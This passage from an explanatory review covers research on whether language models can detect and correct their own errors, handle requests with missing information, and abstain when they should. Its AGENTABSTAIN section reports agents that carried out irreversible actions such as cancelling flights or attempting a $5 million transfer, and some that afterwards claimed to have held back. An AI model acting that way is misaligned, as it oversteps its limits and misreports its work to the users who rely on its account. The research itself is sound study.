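The answer key helped because it kept the model from revising right answers. Without it, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer on GSM8K to a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them. GPT-4 was tested on samples of 200 questions, so its two-point drop on CommonSenseQA amounts to four answers. Its drop on GSM8K is more convincing, and GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy.

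Some earlier gains from self-correction came from fuller instructions. In a constrained writing task, the request for feedback had described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate among copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0%, while a majority vote reached 88.2%.

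Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model for feedback on its own answers worked in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to this method, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, or after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) on large amounts of data. These conclusions concern models from 2024 or earlier, and later results are more mixed.

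### Gemma checks its trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, and asked it to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. In a final prompt, they gave it the question, the answer and the verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling couldn't explain a change of answer.

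Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Because it rarely rejected a right answer, an N was strong evidence of an error, while a Y added little evidence that the answer was right.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers that it had rejected and 27% of those that it had endorsed. Only about a third of the changes to wrong answers produced the right one, so detecting an error was often not enough to correct it. Of the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, it had just endorsed about 330, so its second answer contradicted its verdict surprisingly often.

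Part of the 3.7-point gain may come from letting the model reason rather than from the check. The model was told not to reason in the first prompt but not in the last one, and its second answers often contained some reasoning.

Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probability predicted the verdict no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5), while stated confidence did better (about 0.7). This is harder to reconcile with the shared-weights argument, because if a check merely repeated the process that produced the answer, Gemma should have rejected the wrong answers it had given the lowest probability. The check seems to draw on something other than the probabilities that selected the answer, even though it misses most of the errors.

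To test whether Gemma could recognise wrong answers it hadn't written, Kumaran and colleagues took 1,929 of the questions and had GPT-4o write three false answers to each. The prompt attributed these to a "candidate". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions.

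This comparison exaggerates the effect of authorship. Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas the false answers covered all 1,929 questions, most of which it could answer correctly. When it replaced a false answer, it gave the right one 83–89% of the time. The experiment shows that Gemma recognises a wrong answer well when it can produce the right one, which it can do much less often on the questions it got wrong.

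How often Gemma confirms its own answers also depends on the task. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the pairs where "neither" was correct, Gemma confirmed only 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. It caught more errors here, and accuracy on these pairs rose from 59.4% to 66.1% even though it rejected nearly half of its right answers.

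### What the activations add

Kumaran and colleagues also found signs that Gemma evaluates its answer before being asked to. They recorded its activations at the line break between the answer and the request for a check, and trained a probe on them to predict whether the verdict would be Y or N. The probe's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a formula that combined token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was in fact right. Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.958 and the formula's was 0.715.

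To test whether Gemma uses this information, researchers scrambled the answer in the prompt, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the same activation from an intact prompt had no effect, probably because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

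The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's judgment of its own answer, not how well it detects errors. If Gemma is about to judge a wrong answer correct, the probe will usually predict that judgment, so it can't recover the 68% of errors that the check misses. Finding those would take a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong, as Tan and colleagues' was.

Gemma's activations held some information that its outputs lacked. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, nothing in the outputs predicted which changes would succeed. A probe on the activations predicted this with an AUROC of 0.614, slightly better than guessing. On the MNLI pairs, the probe's AUROC was 0.862. For a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe reached 0.679 on trivia, compared with 0.575 for the model's outputs.

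None of this counts as self-detection, because a person who can see only Gemma's text can't use it. A probe that works on one task may also fail on another. The probe that predicted successful corrections on MNLI did no better than chance on trivia, and the trivia probe scored only 0.547 on MNLI.

### Errors that a model corrects only for someone else

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why it leaves the error in its own reply.

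Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its success rate. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests ranged from false sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 to flawed solutions to competition problems. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

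Moving the error from the user's message to the model's reply also changes whether a response is expected. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 invites a response, and correcting the sum is the natural one. When the same sentence is in the model's reply, the reply already looks complete, and nobody has asked for a check. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop at that point. Tsui's next test supports this explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the word gives no hint of what is wrong.

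Adding "Wait" to every answer would be a simple safeguard if it didn't lead models to change right answers. Tsui's tests all began with an error, so they don't show whether it does. The losses that Huang and colleagues recorded came largely from models revising answers that were already right.

Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. In the datasets used to teach ordinary models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two of the three reasoning datasets, the typical example contains 30 to 170 of them. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them about mathematics, cut its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly mathematical.

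Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies. The Qwen3 models give the cleanest comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. After an inserted error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning on.

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, but reducing the blind spot doesn't seem to require it. A version of Llama 70B that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had almost no blind spot on the two mathematical sets and a blind spot of 11% on the simplest questions. An 8B version trained the same way still had a blind spot of 49% on the simplest questions, so imitation doesn't always remove the problem.

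These figures all come from errors that Tsui inserted, many of which the model would never have made. When Tsui collected models' own errors and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to fix at least that share of their own errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, or they may have needed a different prompt. This range is far lower than 64.5%, and it is more relevant to estimating how many real mistakes a change of attribution could help models correct.

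### Training a model to check itself

In all of these experiments except Tsui's fine-tuning, the researchers took a finished model and either prompted it to judge its answer or let it continue. Developers can also train a model to judge its own work accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs, where every step has to be correct, not just the final answer. They first found that when they prompted a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

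That verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Its reward depended on how close its score was to theirs, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained it further with a second check on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The average quality of its critiques, as measured by this check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

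The model that writes the proofs then had to score its own work, and its reward combined two parts:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score).

The verifier assigns the proof score. The self-assessment score is high if the model's own score matches the verifier's and its critique is sound. The table gives the total reward when the critique is fully sound.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
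|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the model gets the most reward by scoring it accurately, even when that means reporting a flaw. It can get a higher reward by finding the flaw and repairing the proof before it finishes.

After this training, the model could improve its proofs by rereading them. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate attempts per problem, each with up to seven revisions. Average scores rose as they allowed more revisions, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored above the average. The evidence is somewhat circular because the verifier scored the proofs, and the proof-writing model had started from a copy of the verifier.

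The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts marked the proofs. The same model wrote the proofs and checked each candidate 64 times. It completely solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 Olympiad, 4 of 6 from China's 2024 Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. The proofs that solved these problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model typically found real flaws in its own work. This is evidence against the claim that a model must repeat its errors when it judges itself. But only four problems were not fully solved, which is far too few to estimate how often the check would pass a wrong proof.

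Prompting relies on the model's existing ability to check answers. Training can add to that ability. The mathematicians' marks, for example, gave the model information about its errors that its own outputs didn't contain. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human marking with repeated checks by the verifier. They report that these automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements.

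Learning to judge may also make a model better at solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge their own solutions, then tested them on six benchmarks. The models solved about as many problems as versions trained only to produce solutions, and used much shorter reasoning. Because the benchmarks measured problem solving, this is evidence of mitigation rather than detection. It also suggests that the two abilities overlap considerably. If so, a model may be least able to check its answers on the problems it is worst at solving.

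Proofs suit this kind of training because a proof contains nearly everything needed to check it. Checking the date of a bridge requires outside information. A similar reward might teach model A to admit doubt about Orrin Vale, but it wouldn't teach the model the right date.

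## Errors caused by information missing from the prompt

Model A's wrong date for the Orrin Vale bridge came from its training, and another model may have learned the right one. But some answers depend on facts that no model could have learned in training, such as a particular user's current time zone. If the user doesn't supply the fact and the model can't get it another way, sampling the answer again or asking the model to critique it won't show whether the model guessed right.

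### Two states of the world, one prompt

Let x be everything in the model's input, including documents and earlier messages, and let θ be its weights. Suppose x fits two states of the world, s₁ and s₂, and the right answer is a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. The state can affect the output only through the prompt and the weights. Both are the same in the two states, so the model gives any output y with the same probability:

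P(y | x, θ, s₁) = P(y | x, θ, s₂).

Now add a detector that sees only the prompt, the output and the weights. Its chance of raising the alarm, r(x, y, θ), doesn't depend on the state either. Its overall alarm rate is

Σ P(y | x, θ) × r(x, y, θ),

summed over all outputs y. Nothing in this sum refers to s₁ or s₂, so the detector raises the alarm equally often in both.

If the model answers a₁, it is right in s₁ and wrong in s₂, but the detector is equally likely to flag the answer in either state. A detector that flags 90% of these answers when they are wrong must also flag 90% of them when they are right, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem, because its probabilities for a₁ and a₂ still add up to at most 1, which means its error rates in the two states add up to at least 1.

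A probe on the model's activations has the same limit, because the detector may use the weights and so can already compute those activations. A second model that reads the same prompt also has this limit, unless its weights contain the missing fact.

The argument requires the weights to be the same in both states, which isn't true of most facts in an encyclopedia. If someone other than Darwin had written *The Origin of Species*, the training data would have been different, and so would the weights. The bridge example is less clear. If model A learned the date from a single misprinted leaflet, its weights would be the same whether the bridge opened in 1943 or the leaflet was wrong, and no detector limited to model A could tell these cases apart. This limit doesn't apply to model B if it learned the date from another source, but there may be no model that learned the time zone from another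 source.

### A meeting without a time zone

Suppose 1,000 users send an assistant requests such as "Book a call with Lena for 3 pm on Thursday". None of the requests mentions a time zone, and the assistant has no other record of the users' time zones. Of these users, 70% are in zone A and 30% are in zone B. If the assistant always assumes zone A, it will get 300 bookings wrong, and its output won't show which ones.

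Repeated sampling gives zone A every time, so semantic entropy is 0 for all 1,000 bookings. A stated confidence of 70% would be perfectly calibrated but the same for every booking. A reviewer who checks 200 bookings flagged by any detector of this kind should expect to find about 60 errors, the same as in 200 picked at random.

The detector can score higher if the assistant's answers vary, but correcting the answers it flags leaves as many errors as always picking zone A. Suppose the assistant picks zone A for 70% of bookings and zone B for 30%, regardless of who is asking. It now gets about 420 wrong. Flagging every zone B booking catches 210 of these errors and raises the AUROC to 0.67, but changing all the flagged bookings to zone A only brings the number of errors back to 300. The detector relies on zone A being more common, which the assistant could have used in the first place.

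Training can greatly improve such guesses. A model can use the fact that most users of a service live in one country, or infer a likely location from a user's spelling. If it guesses right 95% of the time, only 50 of the 1,000 bookings would be wrong. This is mitigation because errors become rarer, but the remaining 50 are no easier to find. Good guesses can also make a model seem better at gathering information than it is. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of the cases right in MediQ, a test of medical questioning, from the incomplete information it had at the start.

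### Ambiguous requests and overlooked facts

A request can be ambiguous without being underspecified. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the language, and underspecification as a property of the request together with its context. "Meet me at the bank" is ambiguous, but a conversation about a canoe trip may make clear which kind of bank the speaker means. "3 pm on Thursday" contains no ambiguous word, but without a time zone it still fits more than one booking. Some researchers instead count an ambiguous instruction as one form of underspecification.

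The time zone might also be in the user's calendar, which the assistant can open, or in an earlier message that the assistant has already read. The two-states argument applies only while the fact is outside the input, so it stops applying once the assistant opens the calendar and the time zone enters the input. It never applied to the earlier message, because a detector that rereads the conversation could find the conflict.

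These distinctions matter most for agents, which are LLMs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-5-mini. Half came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and half from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

| What went wrong | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information it needed | 11 | 8 |
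| The agent had the information but acted against it | 10 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 2 |

In one AppWorld task, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all apps. The agent deleted it from one and never checked whether the others stored it. The samples are small, and another language model classified the AppWorld failures, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the agent already had the necessary facts in its context when it made many of these errors, and the two-states argument is no reason to expect a detector to miss those.

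A model can also have all the facts and draw the wrong conclusion. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions, then gave several other models the same finished set of questions and answers. Some of these models identified the hidden object more reliably than others.

### Noticing that something is missing

A model can notice that a request doesn't mention a time zone without knowing the user's time zone. The two-states argument shows only that the model can't identify the wrong bookings among the 1,000. It can still recognise that all 1,000 requests are incomplete. Flagging every incomplete request would be useful if the model could then ask for the missing information.

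Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem outside the general-knowledge games omits the values of some variables, which the model can request one at a time. A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values would determine the answer, whatever the values are. The number k is the size of the smallest sufficient set. For example, if a request to book a call leaves out both the day and the time zone, k is 2.

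One of their examples is a guessing game in which the hidden animal can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If it has gills, it must be the shark, so one question may be enough. But if it is the turtle, the model needs all three answers to rule out the others, so k is 3.

The 9,006 tasks are grouped into families, one for each problem. Tasks in a family have the same starting information but different hidden answers, which applies the two-states argument to test design. A model that always guesses the most likely answer will be right on only one task in each family, so it can't do well without obtaining more information.

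The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models, answered "none" only 0.6% of the time when asked how many variables were missing from the logic problems. The question itself suggested that something might be missing, which weakens this result as evidence that models notice gaps. The figure also covers only incomplete problems, so it doesn't show how often the models would report a gap in a complete one.

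Estimating the size of the gap, k, was harder. Accuracy fell below 50% when k was 2 or more, and at k = 2 the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. Choosing the right variables was harder still. No model picked an exact smallest set more than 40% of the time at k = 2 or 20% at k = 3, and telling them the true k helped only a little. The models solved the logic problems when Huang, Zhang and colleagues supplied all the missing values, so reasoning wasn't the main obstacle.

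In the full task, the models asked for one value at a time and decided when to answer. They often stopped before they had enough information to determine the answer. For 12 of 14 models, asking for an irrelevant variable first and a relevant one second lowered the chance of getting enough information by less than five percentage points. Persistence mattered more as k grew. The correlation between a model's average number of turns and its success rose from 0.19 at k = 1 to 0.66 at k = 3, though with so few models this is only rough evidence.

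After adjusting for other factors, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that models whose reasoning recognised that information was missing were no more likely to obtain enough of it, but models that mentioned the particular variables they needed were. Recognising that a request is incomplete may therefore be of little use unless the model can also work out what is missing, such as the time zone.

Models seem much less likely to notice gaps when nobody asks about them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They looked at 176 cases where researchers added information to a query after seeing the agent's answer. The original queries most often lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period or population (45%), or a precise technical term (37%). Wen and colleagues then removed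 the same kinds of information from benchmark queries and gave both versions to three agents.

The agents usually answered the incomplete queries without mentioning any gap. Their reports met fewer of the original query's requirements, especially when the scope or technical terms were missing. But for the two agents whose citations could be checked, the share of cited documents that supported the report's claims didn't change significantly. Checking each claim against its source wouldn't reveal that a report covered the wrong population, because the sources don't contain the user's intention.

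Sometimes an agent recognised the gap, stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four kinds of incomplete query, these reports lost more quality than those where the agent noticed nothing. Stating an assumption therefore doesn't guarantee a useful answer, but this comparison doesn't show that it makes a report worse. The agents may have recognised the larger gaps and missed the smaller ones, as Wen and colleagues suggest.

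### Agents that act first and abstain afterwards

An agent that guesses a missing detail may send money or delete a file before anyone can correct it. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One version of each task gives the agent everything it needs, and the other changes one detail of the request, the tools or the environment so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

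An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and abstains in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that acts at random scores at most 25% on average. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, Liu and colleagues checked the log of the agent's actions and had GPT-5.4 judge its final message, so an agent that sends the email and then says it declined fails.

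Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Across all models, agents succeeded in 80.6% of the versions where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Only some of these tasks involve missing information. On average, the 17 models passed about 51% of the pairs where a required detail is missing and 39% of the pairs where the requested action is ambiguous. The same agent can do much better on one category than the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 69% of the missing-detail pairs but 33% of the ambiguous ones. With only 30 to 39 pairs in each category, small differences between models mean little.

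Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. In one such task, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy document. The file's own details give the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025, and the agent can see both. In the categories where the problem appears only after the agent starts work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had shown the agent the reason to stop, which the agent then overlooked or disregarded.

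Some agents abstained too late. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where they should have abstained, agents carried out the action and then claimed to have held back. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in about one in ten of the relevant runs on tasks that involved changing something. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models pointed out the contradiction only after cancelling the flight, when asking a question couldn't restore the reservation.

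Higher stakes didn't make the agents much more careful. GPT-5.4 classified 63% of their responses as refusals when the task would change something and 62% when it only called for a report. In one simulation, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

### What missing goals, context and constraints cost

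Some kinds of missing information cause more harm than others. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version contained all the necessary information, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes the files and sources to use, and the constraints are rules about what the agent may do or access.

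Five models ran every version three times with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Huang, Li and colleagues scored every run against the original task, even when the agent hadn't seen all of its requirements. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and obeyed the constraints. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the tests, so the last column estimates what would have happened if a user had supplied all the information whenever an agent asked.

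| Information given | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Success | Estimated success if a user answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
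| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the prompt left out the goal, most runs didn't finish the task, so a user would often notice that something had gone wrong. Missing constraints are more worrying. Agents still completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full information, but every completed run broke a rule that the agent hadn't seen. The agent may not be at fault for breaking an unstated rule, but a user who checks only the finished work won't see that the agent opened a file it shouldn't have.

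Agents also rarely asked about constraints. The estimated gain from asking was 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only 3.2 when the constraints were missing. Since success without constraints was 0%, the smaller gain implies that agents asked a question in only about 4% of those runs. Missing constraints are harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal, because a request that omits a prohibition still looks complete.

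These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a single question would recover all the missing information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a simulated user to question. They removed one or two pieces of information from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on these versions to check whether the missing information mattered, since an agent can sometimes infer it.

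On 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions by itself and 78% when it could ask the simulated user. The drop from 100% to 47% partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, because half of them came from a group that agents had consistently failed. The improvement from asking is more informative. It was large, but the model still failed 22% of the incomplete versions even though the user had the missing information.

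The results by type of gap partly resemble AM-Bench's. Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks with part of the goal missing, 37% with a constraint missing and 41% with an input missing, such as the location of a file. With background knowledge missing, it solved 92%, and asking made no difference. Pu and colleagues call this category "context", but in AM-Bench that term also covers files and sources, so the two figures for missing context aren't comparable. In *LHAW*, asking about constraints raised success from 37% to 78%. Its constraints are often details such as a threshold or a date range, and a missing detail of this kind is easier to notice than a missing prohibition.

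Omitting information does more damage than stating it vaguely, but the agent is more likely to notice the omission. This helps explain why the two studies also seem to disagree about which is worse. In AM-Bench, success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly harmful, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a complete omission might prompt a question. In AM-Bench's estimates, success was lower with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one if nobody answered the agent's questions, but higher if a user did.

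Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Claude's higher success rate without asking suggests that it could recover much of the missing information from the code.

Looking up a fact can be better than asking the user when the fact is available. Jiang and colleagues added a second agent that pauses the main agent before any action that would change something. It searches the earlier steps for relevant facts and looks up others without changing anything, then approves or rejects the action. Together with a prompt that encouraged the main agent to explore first, this raised GPT-5-mini's success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. The gain comes both from looking up missing facts and from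 recovering ones the main agent had overlooked. Look-ups also help only when the environment contains the answer, which it doesn't if only the user knows the time zone.

### What a detector can learn from true statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about whether a detector can learn to recognise a hallucinating model when its training examples are all true statements. The paper represents each possible world as the set of statements true in it. K is the set for the actual world, and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

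The detector has the list of possible worlds but no indication of which one is actual. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a particular statement is in G or in any of the possible worlds. After each true statement it receives, it gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, after finitely many statements, its verdict is right and never changes again.

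Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if a learner could identify the actual world from the same true statements. The "if" direction is straightforward, because a learner that has identified the actual world can search the model's statements for one that is false there.

Conversely, if a working detector exists, a learner can run it on each possible world as if that world were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any world that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any world that contains a false one. The learner picks the first world on the list that passes both tests, which is eventually the actual world. So detection is no easier than identification, which is impossible for most lists of worlds.

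For example, suppose a model generates the claim that every ticket in an endless numbered series is valid. Either this is true, or only the first m tickets are valid for some number m. The detector receives tickets 1 to 50, repeated over and over. If only 50 tickets are valid, it must eventually flag the claim as a hallucination. Once it does, ticket 51 appears, and the first 51 tickets repeat until the detector flags the claim again. Then ticket 52 appears, and so on. If this continues forever, every ticket is valid and the claim is true, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times.

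Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. They state that no detector works for this example. This appears to be a mistake, because the smallest number in each set identifies the set and must eventually appear among the examples. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

Detection becomes possible for any countable list of worlds if the detector eventually receives every possible statement labelled true or false. It rejects the model as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce, and accepts the model until then. In the ticket example, if only 50 tickets are valid, the detector will eventually receive a label showing that ticket 51 is invalid and reject the model's claim. If all the tickets are valid, no such label will appear and the detector will keep accepting the model.

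Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on expert feedback. It does show why wrong examples are valuable, but the detector in the proof hardly learns, because it can wait for each statement's label to arrive and doesn't generalise from one label to another. The theorem gives no estimate of how many labels a practical detector would need.

The negative result is also narrower in practice than its title might suggest. It requires a detector to be right in every world, so one that gave the right verdict in 95% of them would count as a failure. The detector's verdict applies to the whole model rather than a particular answer, and the model has no prompts. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications, such as error-free examples and unlimited computing time, make the detector's task easier and the negative result more convincing. This is reasonable for the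 negative result, but the same simplifications make the positive result harder to apply to real detectors.

Labels do help detectors generalise in practice. The probes and the proof verifier described earlier learned from answers or proofs that someone had marked as right or wrong, then judged new ones. This works when wrong answers have something in common that right answers lack. The meeting requests have no such pattern, so labels on thousands of past bookings could teach a detector that 30% of users are in zone B, but they wouldn't show which zone the next user is in.

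## Detecting, handling and mitigating an error

Engineers dealt with errors they couldn't prevent long before LLMs existed, and their vocabulary helps clarify what a system can do about a wrong answer. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is an incorrect part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure happens when the service the user receives departs from correct service.

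If model A has learned the wrong date for the Orrin Vale bridge, the fault is in its weights and stays dormant until somebody asks about the bridge. When A answers with the wrong date, 1943, A has failed. But if A is part of a larger system that checks answers before showing them, the wrong date is still only an error in that system, which fails when the date reaches a user. The system has to detect and handle the error after A writes the date and before a user sees it.

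Avižienis and colleagues call an error "detected" once a signal indicates its presence, and "latent" until then. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, lists three ways to remove a detected error. Rollback returns the system to a saved state, rollforward moves it to a new state without the error, and compensation uses spare information to work out the correct state. An assistant rolls back when it deletes its answer and starts again from the question, and rolls forward when it replaces the answer with "I don't know".

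Compensation can also run all the time, whether or not anything has detected an error. Voting over repeated samples works this way, so it is a form of mitigation. Better training data also counts as mitigation, because it prevents some faults.

### Where language models strain the definitions

A conventional program that divides by zero raises an exception, which stops the program or passes control to recovery code. A model that writes 1943 instead of 1934 raises no exception, because every step of the computation has worked as designed. Ordinary software can also produce wrong results silently, but LLMs usually fail this way. Some standard checks miss these errors too. An integrity check can confirm that nothing has corrupted a stored item, but the item may have been wrong from the start (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

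Retrying is also less useful against self-consistent errors, because they behave like the results of solid faults. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if people can reproduce it reliably and elusive if they can't. Most faults left in large, complex software are elusive, since they depend on rare combinations of conditions, so going back and trying again often works. A solid fault will produce the same error again, and tolerating it takes a second version with a separate design.

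Scattered guesses look more like the results of elusive faults, but only partly. A program that crashed because of a rare timing problem will probably give the right result on the second run, whereas a model that never learned a fact will guess again. Retrying can therefore reveal this kind of error without correcting it.

An agent's retry can even add an error. Conventional payment systems avoid charging twice by attaching a key to each request and ignoring any request whose key they have already received. Wang and colleagues note that an agent's model rewrites the request each time, so the second request may differ from the first, and a key derived from the first may not match. If a payment to Lena goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay her again.

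### Five cases

The table shows how detection, handling and mitigation apply to the kinds of error described so far, assuming that the system can use only the model's own outputs to detect errors but may use other means to handle those it detects.

| Case | Do the outputs permit detection? | Is handling possible? | Where only mitigation remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered guess | Usually, because repeated answers disagree | Yes, by withholding the answer or looking up the fact | Guesses that happen to agree |
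| Self-consistent error | Not by repetition, though a self-check catches some | Only for the errors that the self-check flags | The rest, which may be most of them |
| Slip in checkable reasoning | Often, if the model works through the step again | Yes, if the model can then get the step right | Slips that the model repeats when it checks |
| Recognised gap in the request | The gap is detectable, but a wrong guess isn't | Yes, by asking or looking up the fact before acting | Gaps that nobody can fill in time |
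| Unrecognised gap in the request | No | No | All such errors |

An error can belong to more than one row. For example, an arithmetic slip that the model makes in every sample is also self-consistent, and the model's ability to catch it depends on whether the check uses a different procedure. A gap can also move from one row to another, since asking the model what is missing may turn an unrecognised gap into a recognised one.

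When the model recognises a gap in the request, the system can act before an error occurs. If the model misses the gap, developers can still make a wrong guess less harmful. For example, if the assistant always writes the time zone into the invitation, the user or Lena may notice a mistake that the assistant didn't detect.

### One self-check on 1,000 answers

When Gemma checked its own trivia answers for Kumaran and colleagues, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers at the same accuracy, these rates give:

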